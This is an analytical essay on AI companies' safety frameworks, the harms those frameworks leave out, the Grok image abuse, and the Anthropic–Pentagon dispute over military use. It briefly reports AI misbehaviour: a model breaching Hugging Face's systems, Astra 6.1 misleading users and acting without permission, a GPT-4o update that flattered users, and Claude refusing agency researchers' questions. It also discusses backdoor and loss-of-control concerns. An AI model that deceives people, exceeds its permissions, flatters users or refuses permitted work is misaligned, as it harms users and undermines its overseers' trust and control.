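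That trigger is more sensitive than OpenAI's Critical level, which requires a fivefold speed-up, although the two companies measure from different baselines. But Anthropic attaches softer consequences to it. It plans ambitious security projects, detailed logs of AI development and an outside review of its risk report, but doesn't promise to halt. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't commit to meeting the recommendations by itself.

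Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps manipulation on its list of tracked risks, whereas OpenAI left persuasion off its list. A model reaches the manipulation threshold, which Google DeepMind calls exploratory, if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes settings, making severe harm more likely. Google DeepMind cites the slow arrival of such harm and society's ability to defend itself as reasons for moderate security around the model.

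Google DeepMind's other thresholds are hard to check from outside. A model reaches the cyberattack threshold if it provides enough help "for additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI, and somebody has to decide how much help that is. The 2026 version added lower thresholds in some areas, including one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks that would be significant but not severe. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the lower thresholds but found that the company still relied on its own judgment with little outside accountability. The framework's governance section is a single paragraph and doesn't name the decision-makers.

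Some policies cover even less. The August 2025 version of xAI's *Risk Management Framework* covered malicious use and loss of control. For loss of control, the condition for release was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure. This threshold was easier to check than Google DeepMind's wording, but it was very lenient, and a model's honesty on a test is only a small part of whether people can control it.

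### What changed in 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that on 7 August the company determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached Critical, its highest threshold, for cyber abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the finding was preliminary and not a formal classification.

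OpenAI's 2025 framework called for a halt at the Critical level until the company had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI paused the Astra work that didn't meet its new security requirements and let some of the rest continue. This arguably followed the framework, if the new requirements were the missing safeguards. But OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, and it was now writing the rules when one might already have reached it.

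On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the decision to Astra and to an earlier incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new approach is meant to combine monitoring, alignment and security at every stage from training to release.

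OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and release to others. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In September it still called them an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify its practices, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By early December, OpenAI appeared not to have published a successor to its April 2025 list of tracked risks.

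OpenAI already acts on some risks outside that list. It now monitors its models for data theft, unauthorised access and destructive behaviour, any of which could be serious without killing thousands of people. In the autumn it also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model had misled users about its actions and gone ahead with tasks without permission. Neither problem is a tracked category. The new measures deal mainly with models that misbehave and do much less about a model that works as intended but slowly harms its user.

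### Does the framework guarantee anything?

In September 2025, Coggins and colleagues used a method from the study of design to examine what OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company's leaders do. The method is based on "affordances", the actions an object makes possible for the people who use it. It grades how strongly an object pushes people towards or away from an action. The grades are "demand", "request", "encourage", "allow", "discourage" and "refuse". Coggins and colleagues applied them to the framework as if it were an object.

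One paper compared OpenAI's framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the research literature into 24 groups. The framework asks staff to evaluate some of the risks in three groups and to research some in three more. It leaves evaluation of the other 18 to the company's discretion, including discrimination, false information, fraud, overreliance on AI and job losses. Even within the group that contains weapons, it doesn't call for tests of whether a model could help develop lethal autonomous weapons or powerful explosives.

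Counting the groups is useful, but it gives each one the same weight, and a list that covered all 24 thinly might protect people less than one that covered fewer well. Coggins and colleagues also found that the framework doesn't require any evaluation, because the chief executive controls the staff and the budget and can decide without the advisory group. Their reading is accurate, but it would apply to almost any voluntary policy, since a company can always ignore a document it wrote for itself. The Department of Defense's hazard standard also lets a senior enough official accept any risk. The grades therefore show that OpenAI made no binding promise, but they probably don't show whether its voluntary policy is careful or careless.

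A third finding, that the framework "encourages" the release of models with Medium abilities, is weaker. OpenAI removed the label "medium" in 2025, saying it had played no part in the work. The earlier version already allowed the company to release models it rated Medium, so dropping the label deprived the public of a warning but didn't make OpenAI any freer to release them.

Governments have since imposed binding requirements. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 to satisfy this law and the EU's rules. Its Preparedness Framework remains a separate, voluntary policy.

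### The scopes in the law

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. The definition exempts lawful activity by the federal government. A disaster that killed 500 people could therefore qualify under SB 53 without counting as severe under the Preparedness Framework.

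The "single incident" requirement excludes more than the numerical thresholds do. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and its medical advice kills one in every ten million of them each year (an invented rate). That would be 100 deaths a year, twice California's figure, but the law would never count them because each incident would have only one victim.

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk more broadly. It includes effects on public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties for general-purpose models, then names four risks that its signatories must always assess:

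- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

The code also asks companies to look for other systemic risks, so it could in principle cover harms that none of the companies list, if regulators insist on it.

The law has so far widened the scope only partly, as OpenAI's treatment of manipulation shows. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework, but it had to cover manipulation in the one it wrote for regulators. That framework sets tiers for the other three risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI says that its approach is at an early stage and that watching for abuse after release may work better than testing beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations, which depend on who is using the model and for what. But before release, researchers can use volunteers to measure how far a model can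 shift people's opinions, so the argument is less convincing as a reason to skip that test.

### Harms below and beside the thresholds

The frameworks are explicitly limited in scope. OpenAI's first version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, assigned bias, false answers and misuse to other safety work. The table shows where some of the excluded harms are handled.

| Harm | Why it misses the thresholds | Company measures that cover some of it |
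|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Builds up slowly, one user at a time | OpenAI's research on emotional well-being and protections for teenagers |
| Wrong medical or legal advice | Many small incidents | General work on accuracy |
| Discrimination | Often causes no death or property damage, and existed before AI | OpenAI's work on bias; Anthropic's research on effects on society |
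| Influence operations | Too slow and indirect for OpenAI's list | Bans on political use, investigations of accounts, and Google DeepMind's exploratory threshold |
| Gradual effects on work and politics | Spread over years, with no single incident | Mostly research |

Job losses could easily pass the severity test. If AI cost four million people $50,000 each in lost pay, the total would be $200 billion, which meets OpenAI's dollar figure. Job losses would still probably fail the last test, because they would accumulate over months or years and governments could compensate people. Economic gains elsewhere might also outweigh the losses, but the framework has no step for assessing whether they would.

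Unlike a threshold, a company's other policies don't oblige it to hold a model back. Its usage rules limit what customers may do, and its model guidelines describe how its models should behave. Under the October 2026 version of OpenAI's guidelines, the Model Spec, models should help users make their own decisions, which relates to the risks of dependence and manipulation. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new text. OpenAI continued to sell them. If those models had lacked the safeguards for a High biological risk, the company's Preparedness Framework would have called for a delay.

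Many specialists no longer treat these harms as a separate subject. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists both biased outputs and cyberattacks among the risks of the most capable models. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda published in July (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), lists mental health and consumer protection as a priority area alongside biological and cyber risks. Its more than 100 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

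Bengio and colleagues also propose ways to assess harms to users. Testers could measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when their beliefs are harmful. Companies could study effects on mental health through real-world trials and release a model to gradually larger groups, as drug companies do. These methods are less mature than tests of hacking skill, but they suggest that companies could set thresholds for some everyday harms, even if the first ones were crude.

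### The case for a separate list

Companies have good reasons to treat severe and irreversible risks separately. A company that discovers its model gives bad medical advice can correct the model, apologise and pay compensation, but nobody can recall an engineered virus. Bad advice also leads to complaints and lawsuits that push the company to improve, while a rare catastrophe gives no such warning. Drastic remedies such as halting development make sense for only a few dangers, so a company may be willing to enforce only a short list.

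Comparing expected deaths can also support this. In the invented example, bad advice kills 100 people a year. A pandemic that killed a million people would match that in expected deaths if its yearly probability were one in 10,000. If AI raises the yearly probability of such a pandemic by more than that, the pandemic is the greater risk, even before considering that it can't be reversed. The companies don't publish their estimates of this increase, so readers can't tell whether they are above or below one in 10,000.

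The argument from learning depends on the company noticing ordinary harms and wanting to fix them. That is plausible for wrong answers, which annoy customers. It is doubtful for emotional dependence, because a user who can't stop talking to a chatbot looks like a loyal customer in the sales figures, and for discrimination when a firm uses the software to reject job applicants, because the people it hurts aren't the ones paying for it. A company most needs a rule it can't quietly set aside in these last two cases, but its strictest policy doesn't cover them.

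A company that keeps a separate list for catastrophes can still set thresholds for other harms. It could halt development over a biological weapon and merely limit a release to 1% of users while it studies an effect on mental health. The military hazard matrix is graded similarly.

The narrow list also affects the decision about catastrophic risks. Under its current policy, Anthropic says in its regular risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Most of the benefits come from ordinary use, like better diagnoses or faster research, but the risks under review are the catastrophic ones. If a model saves 1,000 lives a year through better diagnoses but causes 100 deaths through bad advice, staff who don't subtract those deaths will overstate the benefit by 11% when they weigh it against the catastrophic risk.

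## Misuse and the question of whose conduct is assessed

Assessors can't examine everybody's conduct, so every kind of assessment assumes that some people will behave properly. An operator may misuse a system by mistake, an outsider may misuse it maliciously, and its owner may use it for a wrongful purpose. The procedures described so far cover some of these cases much more thoroughly than others.

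| Kind of assessment | Whose conduct assessors examine | Whom they largely trust |
|---|---|---|
| Product safety standards | Careless or hurried users | Buyers, to choose a decent purpose |
| American military hazard scoring | Operators who make mistakes | Commanders |
| Weapons reviews | Troops who use the weapon as planned | Commanders |
| AI companies' safety frameworks | Outsiders who want to build weapons or hack, and the model itself | Large customers and the company's own executives |

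Owners usually commission the assessment or buy the product, so their misuse gets the least scrutiny. Some trust in owners is unavoidable, since an engineer who designs a truck can't predict which armies will drive it. But in 2026 the Pentagon and one of its AI suppliers went to court over whether the supplier could limit how the Pentagon used its AI.

### Planning for predictable people

Product safety engineers expect people to misuse products in ordinary ways. ISO 12100, the international standard for machine safety, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the designer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. Its examples include lapses of concentration, taking the easiest route, and pressure to keep a machine running whatever happens. If workers tape down a safety switch to save time, the designer has to ask why they do it and change the machine,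 not just add a warning to the manual.

This rule would change how military AI is assessed. An officer who approves a target every 20 seconds because the queue is long is under pressure to keep the machine running. A weapons lawyer can treat these rushed approvals as a departure from normal use, but a machine designer would have to plan for them.

The EU's AI Act adopts the idea for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider must estimate the risks of the intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, remove the risks it can through design, and tell customers about the rest. These duties don't apply yet. They will also cover misuse that results from a system's interaction with other software, which could matter for AI agents that take instructions from each other.

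How far foreseeability extends to deliberate abuse is less settled. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, accepts that foreseeable misuse can be intentional. Few people would expect a knife manufacturer to prevent stabbings, but a manufacturer has a much weaker excuse if it keeps hearing of the same abuse and could stop it with a small change to the product.

### The Grok images

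xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had connected its chatbot Grok to his social network X and given it an image editor. From late December 2025, users replied to photographs of women, and sometimes of children, with requests to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results in public.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of them showing children. It based these estimates on a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images. The figure for children therefore rests on roughly 100 images, and sampling error alone could shift it by a fifth in either direction. Three million is not a count of victims, because the group included pictures of people in swimwear and did not establish how many of the people shown had consented, but even a tenth of that total would be a large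 number for 11 days.

xAI had every opportunity to foresee this. In August 2025 The Verge reported that the company's video generator had made a topless clip of Taylor Swift for a reporter who hadn't asked for nudity. xAI's rules for users already banned pornographic pictures of real people, so somebody there had thought of the abuse. But the company's risk framework concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and it set no test that an image tool had to pass. A trial of a few hundred requests would probably have exposed the problem in an afternoon. The abusers didn't need any of the skills that AI companies test for, only an account.

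On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image requests on X to paying subscribers, which made abusers easier to identify but still let them use the tool if they paid. A few days later X said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. In early February Reuters reporters found that Grok still complied with most of their test requests, even when they told it the person had not consented.

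Regulators moved fairly quickly, though only after the images had spread. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general demanded four days later that xAI stop. On 26 January the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, partly to determine whether X had assessed Grok's risks. The act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of a major new feature before they launch it. European law therefore already required an assessment of this kind of misuse, and the remaining problem was enforcing that requirement.

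### The American guidance on misuse

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), voluntary draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists intimate images made without consent among its examples of misuse. Foundation models are general-purpose models like those behind chatbots. NIST published the first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025.

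NIST asked developers to list the kinds of people who might want to abuse a model, estimate how much harm each could do, and work out how much the model would help them. It then asked developers to protect the model from theft, measure its dangerous abilities, delay its release until the risk is under control, and watch for abuse after release. The company frameworks follow much the same steps.

NIST limited the draft to deliberate misuse, so it left out bias and hallucination, the tendency of models to state invented facts. Both can harm people without anyone intending it, as when a model rejects qualified job applicants or invents a court case. Critics complained about the omission, but this is unfair to NIST, which covered both problems in a companion document on generative AI, also published in July 2024. The criticism applies better to the companies, which wrote thresholds that sound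 binding for the dangers in the misuse draft but few for those in the companion document.

The draft has another gap that matters more for governments. A developer listing possible abusers will think of terrorists, fraudsters and hostile states, but would not normally include a government agency that pays for the model and uses it for purposes the agency's own lawyers have approved.

### "Mind the Gap"

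Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argued in *Mind the Gap* that the debate about AI and national security had focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which AI might one day help somebody build. Meanwhile, companies and armies were already using AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR).

They argue that policymakers chose measures suited to their worry about weapons of mass destruction. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and other proposals would have restricted the publication of a model's weights. In 2024 almost no model reached that threshold, so military use of existing models escaped the reporting rule. A small model that an army had tuned for a single task would escape it too. Microsoft had already pitched using images from OpenAI's DALL-E to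 help train Pentagon computers to "see" a battlefield, and a defence contractor called Primer was advertising software that wrote targeting reports from public sources.

Developers train commercial models on large amounts of personal information, and researchers have extracted training data from models just by querying them. Khlaaf and colleagues concluded that keeping a model's weights secret does not protect the people whose details are in its training data, and they wanted governments to treat personal data as a matter of weapons proliferation. They also suggested that armies might have to keep their systems separate from commercial models, because nobody can trace all the data and labour behind such a model and an enemy could plant a hidden weakness in it.

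The claim about neglected uses has held up well. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. That July the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service. The US military reportedly used Anthropic's model, Claude, in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and commanders used it weeks later to help choose targets in Iran. Yet none of the three best-known company frameworks has a threshold for surveillance or targeting by a government.

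The claim about data is weaker. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that the Israeli targeting systems they cite as precedents were not foundation models, and those systems used information the army had gathered itself. A state trying to find someone has their phone records and is unlikely to rely on what a model retained about them from its training data. The greater danger seems to be that agencies will give a model data they already hold or can buy, which developers can't prevent by removing personal data from their training sets. Khlaaf and colleagues come close to this point in their last recommendation, where they warn that governments can buy data from brokers that they would otherwise need a warrant to get, and then use it to automate decisions.

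American policy, by contrast, has moved against separating military from commercial AI. In his June 2026 memorandum NSPM-11, President Trump told agencies to adapt commercial and open-source models, and to customise or build their own where commercial ones aren't suitable.

### Exemptions for governments

The new AI laws mostly do not cover military use. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The drafters reasoned that national security is the responsibility of each member state and that the law of war is a better way to regulate weapons. If a system has both civilian and military uses, the Act still covers it as a commercial product. The Act also applies when a police force uses a borrowed military system.

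California's SB 53 exempts lawful federal activity, so a developer's published framework can leave such activity out. A state has good reason to include this exemption, because American courts generally don't let states regulate federal operations. The word "lawful" nominally keeps unlawful federal acts in scope. But a company can hardly assess the risk that its biggest customer will break the law without predicting that it will, and few companies would publish that prediction.

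Suppose an agency asks a company for a tool that finds people in drone video. If criminals might use the tool, European and Californian regulators may question the company. If an army uses it, European regulators have no authority over that use, and California's law adds no requirements as long as the use is legal. That leaves only the army's own reviewers, who don't have to estimate how often commanders will break the law.

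### Two uses that Anthropic refused

That left the supplier as one of the few outsiders with any power to object. Most of the agreed facts about what followed come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

American intelligence and defence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them were looser than those for the public. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of stopping it.

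In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave him three days to accept, or the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth also raised the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply something essential to national security. Lin later pointed out that the two threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Anthropic is a danger and the other that it is indispensable.

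Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. Anthropic told the courts that it could lose hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

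### A risk assessment of the supplier

The designation is itself a risk assessment, and Pentagon regulations call for one before officials exclude a supplier. The reasoning in the government's record is a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, dated three days after the public announcement.

The Pentagon assessed how Anthropic might misuse its position as a supplier, but not how the Pentagon itself might misuse Claude. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war, that the model might "drift", and that it might contain hidden biases or back doors. He added that the risk had grown as the company argued with the Pentagon in the press. He gave no probabilities. The law required the Pentagon to find that no milder measure was reasonably available, but Lin found nothing in the record about which milder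 measures it had considered. On 4 March, two days after the date on the memo, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A procurement power for sensitive military systems, enacted after a 2010 Senate report | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
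| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" who sabotages or subverts a system | "Any person" who manipulates a product |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, it followed from refusing a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won, by two judges to one |

In court before Judge Lin, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining reason was that officials did not trust the company. Lin ruled that the officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them and had also failed to meet the law's requirements.

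The appeals judges applied a broader law but asked a narrower question. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's opinion that the 2018 definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the evidence included Claude's refusals to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. That agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The judges also relied on an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about a military operation, although Amodei had told the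 Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in it.

The majority is right that an army depends on whoever trains its models, but this applies to every AI supplier, since any of them could train the next version to refuse something. Anthropic differed in that it had put its refusal in a contract. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had aimed the law at deceptive sabotage, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront" restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. If she is right about the incentive, suppliers with doubts will keep quiet about them, and the Pentagon will know less about what its models can't safely do.

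On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court appears not to have decided by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Lin's injunction blocks the broader ban, while the 2018 law lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own supply chain. Contractors need to remove Claude only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

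### The termination clause

NSPM-11 extended the pressure to other suppliers. The White House told agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. This includes companies that work only as subcontractors. Under one of those policies, no company may have the capability to "prevent use of" an AI system that troops depend on.

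The memorandum doesn't contain the words "any lawful use", and it's debatable whether a limit like Anthropic's would breach it. A limit that a supplier can't enforce arguably gives it no capability to prevent anything, but a supplier that threatens to cancel its contract over a forbidden use might well prevent that use. Nguyen and Horowitz take the stricter view in the introduction to *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, which is that agencies must drop companies that repeatedly limit government use. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year if they need the supplier for national security. They report these exceptions to two White House advisers, but the memorandum doesn't require them to tell Congress.

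The memorandum also forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and makes commanders and agency heads answerable for civil liberties. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses such language as lip service. The memorandum at least restates the law, but it leaves the agency that wants a use to assess whether that use is lawful.

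### The Pentagon's argument

Hegseth's position rests on the principle, shared by most democracies, that elected leaders decide how an army fights. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. A system that combined models from five suppliers might have to comply with five private codes of conduct. People who admire Anthropic's two limits might object if a supplier with different politics refused to let its model help defend an ally.

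Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to depend on that call during an attack. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

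Pentagon officials said the limits were pointless. WFMD, a local radio station, reported that Sean Parnell, the department's spokesman, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If so, accepting the two limits would have changed nothing in practice, but the Pentagon objected to letting a supplier set them at all.

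Limiting a contract to lawful uses also protects people less than it seems to. The most detailed American rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon wrote, can waive and is now rewriting. A contract that allows any lawful use will therefore allow whatever the next version allows, within the law of war and any statutes that Congress passes.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two refusals. Its reason on weapons was an engineering claim. Amodei accepted that autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence but said that today's most advanced models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Testers could check this prediction of malfunction with realistic trials. The Congressional Research Service noted in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon.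 The refusal therefore blocked a future use, for which neither side had published test results.

Anthropic's argument about surveillance was mainly about the law. It told the Pentagon that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law was not written to address. For decades, surveillance was limited partly by how much analysts had time to read. A model can read everything an agency collects or buys, so the same statutes permit much more than legislators expected. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) supported Anthropic in the appeal (ACLU and CDT, *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026).

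Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Even a very accurate system would do harm if it screened a whole population. In an invented example, software screens 270 million adults for 1,000 people who are planning attacks, catches 99% of them and wrongly flags one innocent adult in 1,000. It would flag 990 plotters and about 270,000 innocent people, so about one flagged person in 270 would be a plotter. An assessor could make this calculation without accusing anyone of bad motives.

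The company's conduct supports its claim that it was not trying to run the war. Amodei said it had never objected to a particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to switch.

Anthropic's limits would have protected fewer people than the publicity suggested. The limit on surveillance covered only Americans. Claude could still suggest targets for an officer to approve, so the roughly 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran fell within Anthropic's terms as long as people approved them. A system like Lavender might also have complied. Anthropic's safety framework does not include either of the uses the company refused. The limits were in a usage policy, which the company had already loosened for the Pentagon and could loosen again.

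OpenAI's stated position looks similar. In July it published principles under which its Pentagon contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the contracts match that description, the Pentagon will accept some limits. In February, Amodei wrote in a leaked message to staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". Without the full contracts, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's limits bind the Pentagon or only repeat existing law.

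### Leaving it to Congress

A third position is that Congress, rather than the company or the Pentagon, should set limits on AI in national security. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argues for this because Congress can turn a promise about surveillance into a legal guarantee. OpenAI supports legislation on the riskiest military uses and says companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone".

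Limits set by Congress in a statute would answer the strongest objection to each side. Members of Congress are elected, so the limits would not be one company's private preferences, and they don't run the Pentagon, so it would not be defining its own limits. A statute would also bind every supplier equally, so a company could not lose a contract to a less scrupulous rival by insisting on the limits.

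According to Arms Control Today, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would write the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons into law. The weapons would have to let operators supervise and stop them, keep records of how they selected targets, and return to manual control if something fails. The Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. The draft would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The targeting records could be especially useful because investigators could see how long an officer took to approve a target and what the software had shown.

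The draft has obvious weaknesses. It relies on the Pentagon's shrunken testing office to confirm that systems work in realistic conditions. It keeps the directive's vague phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", although the new design requirements make it somewhat more specific. It is also less specific than rival bills from Democratic senators on domestic surveillance, where Anthropic's complaint about outdated law was strongest.

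It may not pass in this form. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported in mid-November that Congress still had to negotiate the final bill before Democrats take control of both chambers, and that its future was uncertain. Horowitz doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out its own policy on responsible AI, and reports growing concern that parts of the administration might not feel bound by the rules Congress sets.

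A statute also can't replace an assessment. Congress could forbid mass surveillance or require a person to approve each strike, but it could not keep up with the error rate of a model that changes every month or two. Someone would still have to test the model for the intended use, estimate how often an agency might exceed its authority, and show both results to a person with the power to refuse.

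## Release decisions and releases that were reversed

The person who can block a commercial release usually works for the company that wants to sell the model. Some companies have held models back anyway, and others have withdrawn a model within days of launching it. In May 2025 OpenAI published a fairly candid account of one such withdrawal, detailed enough to trace how an unready version of ChatGPT reached the public.

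### From final training to launch

After basic training, a language model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company did this for ChatGPT. Staff first trained the model on a broad set of good answers. They then gave it prompts, scored its replies and adjusted it so that high-scoring replies became more likely. The score combined several "reward signals", such as whether a reply was correct, whether it was safe and whether users liked it. The weight of each signal influenced how the finished model behaved.

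In the spring of 2025 a candidate model then went through four kinds of check. Automated tests measured its mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Experienced staff spent time talking to it, which the company informally called "vibe checks". Safety tests mainly covered what a malicious user could get out of the model and how it answered on subjects such as suicide, and the most capable models also went through the tests for weapons and hacking in the company's safety framework. Finally, in an A/B test, a small share of users got the candidate, and staff looked at how those users rated and used it.

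For a big launch OpenAI also publishes a "system card", a report on the model's safety tests. It made less fuss over smaller updates.

Only some of these checks could stop a launch. OpenAI was not supposed to release a model that failed the tests for malicious use. It also tested for invented facts and deception, but used those results mostly to track progress over time.

### Who can stop a launch

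Executives decide on releases at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic's chief executive and its "responsible scaling officer", an employee in charge of the safety policy, make the final decision on each risk report. They normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, after they decide. At least 200 Anthropic employees see the full report and can complain anonymously, so they would know if an executive ignored bad results. Neither company's policy gives a veto to a government or an outside evaluator.

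These arrangements are meant for severe risks and hardly affect an update that changes only a chatbot's manner. OpenAI's account of the update that went wrong does not name the people who approved it.

### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Among other changes, staff had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

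By Sunday, OpenAI staff could see that something was wrong with the model. They changed its system prompt that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users but didn't say how many of them had used the faulty version.

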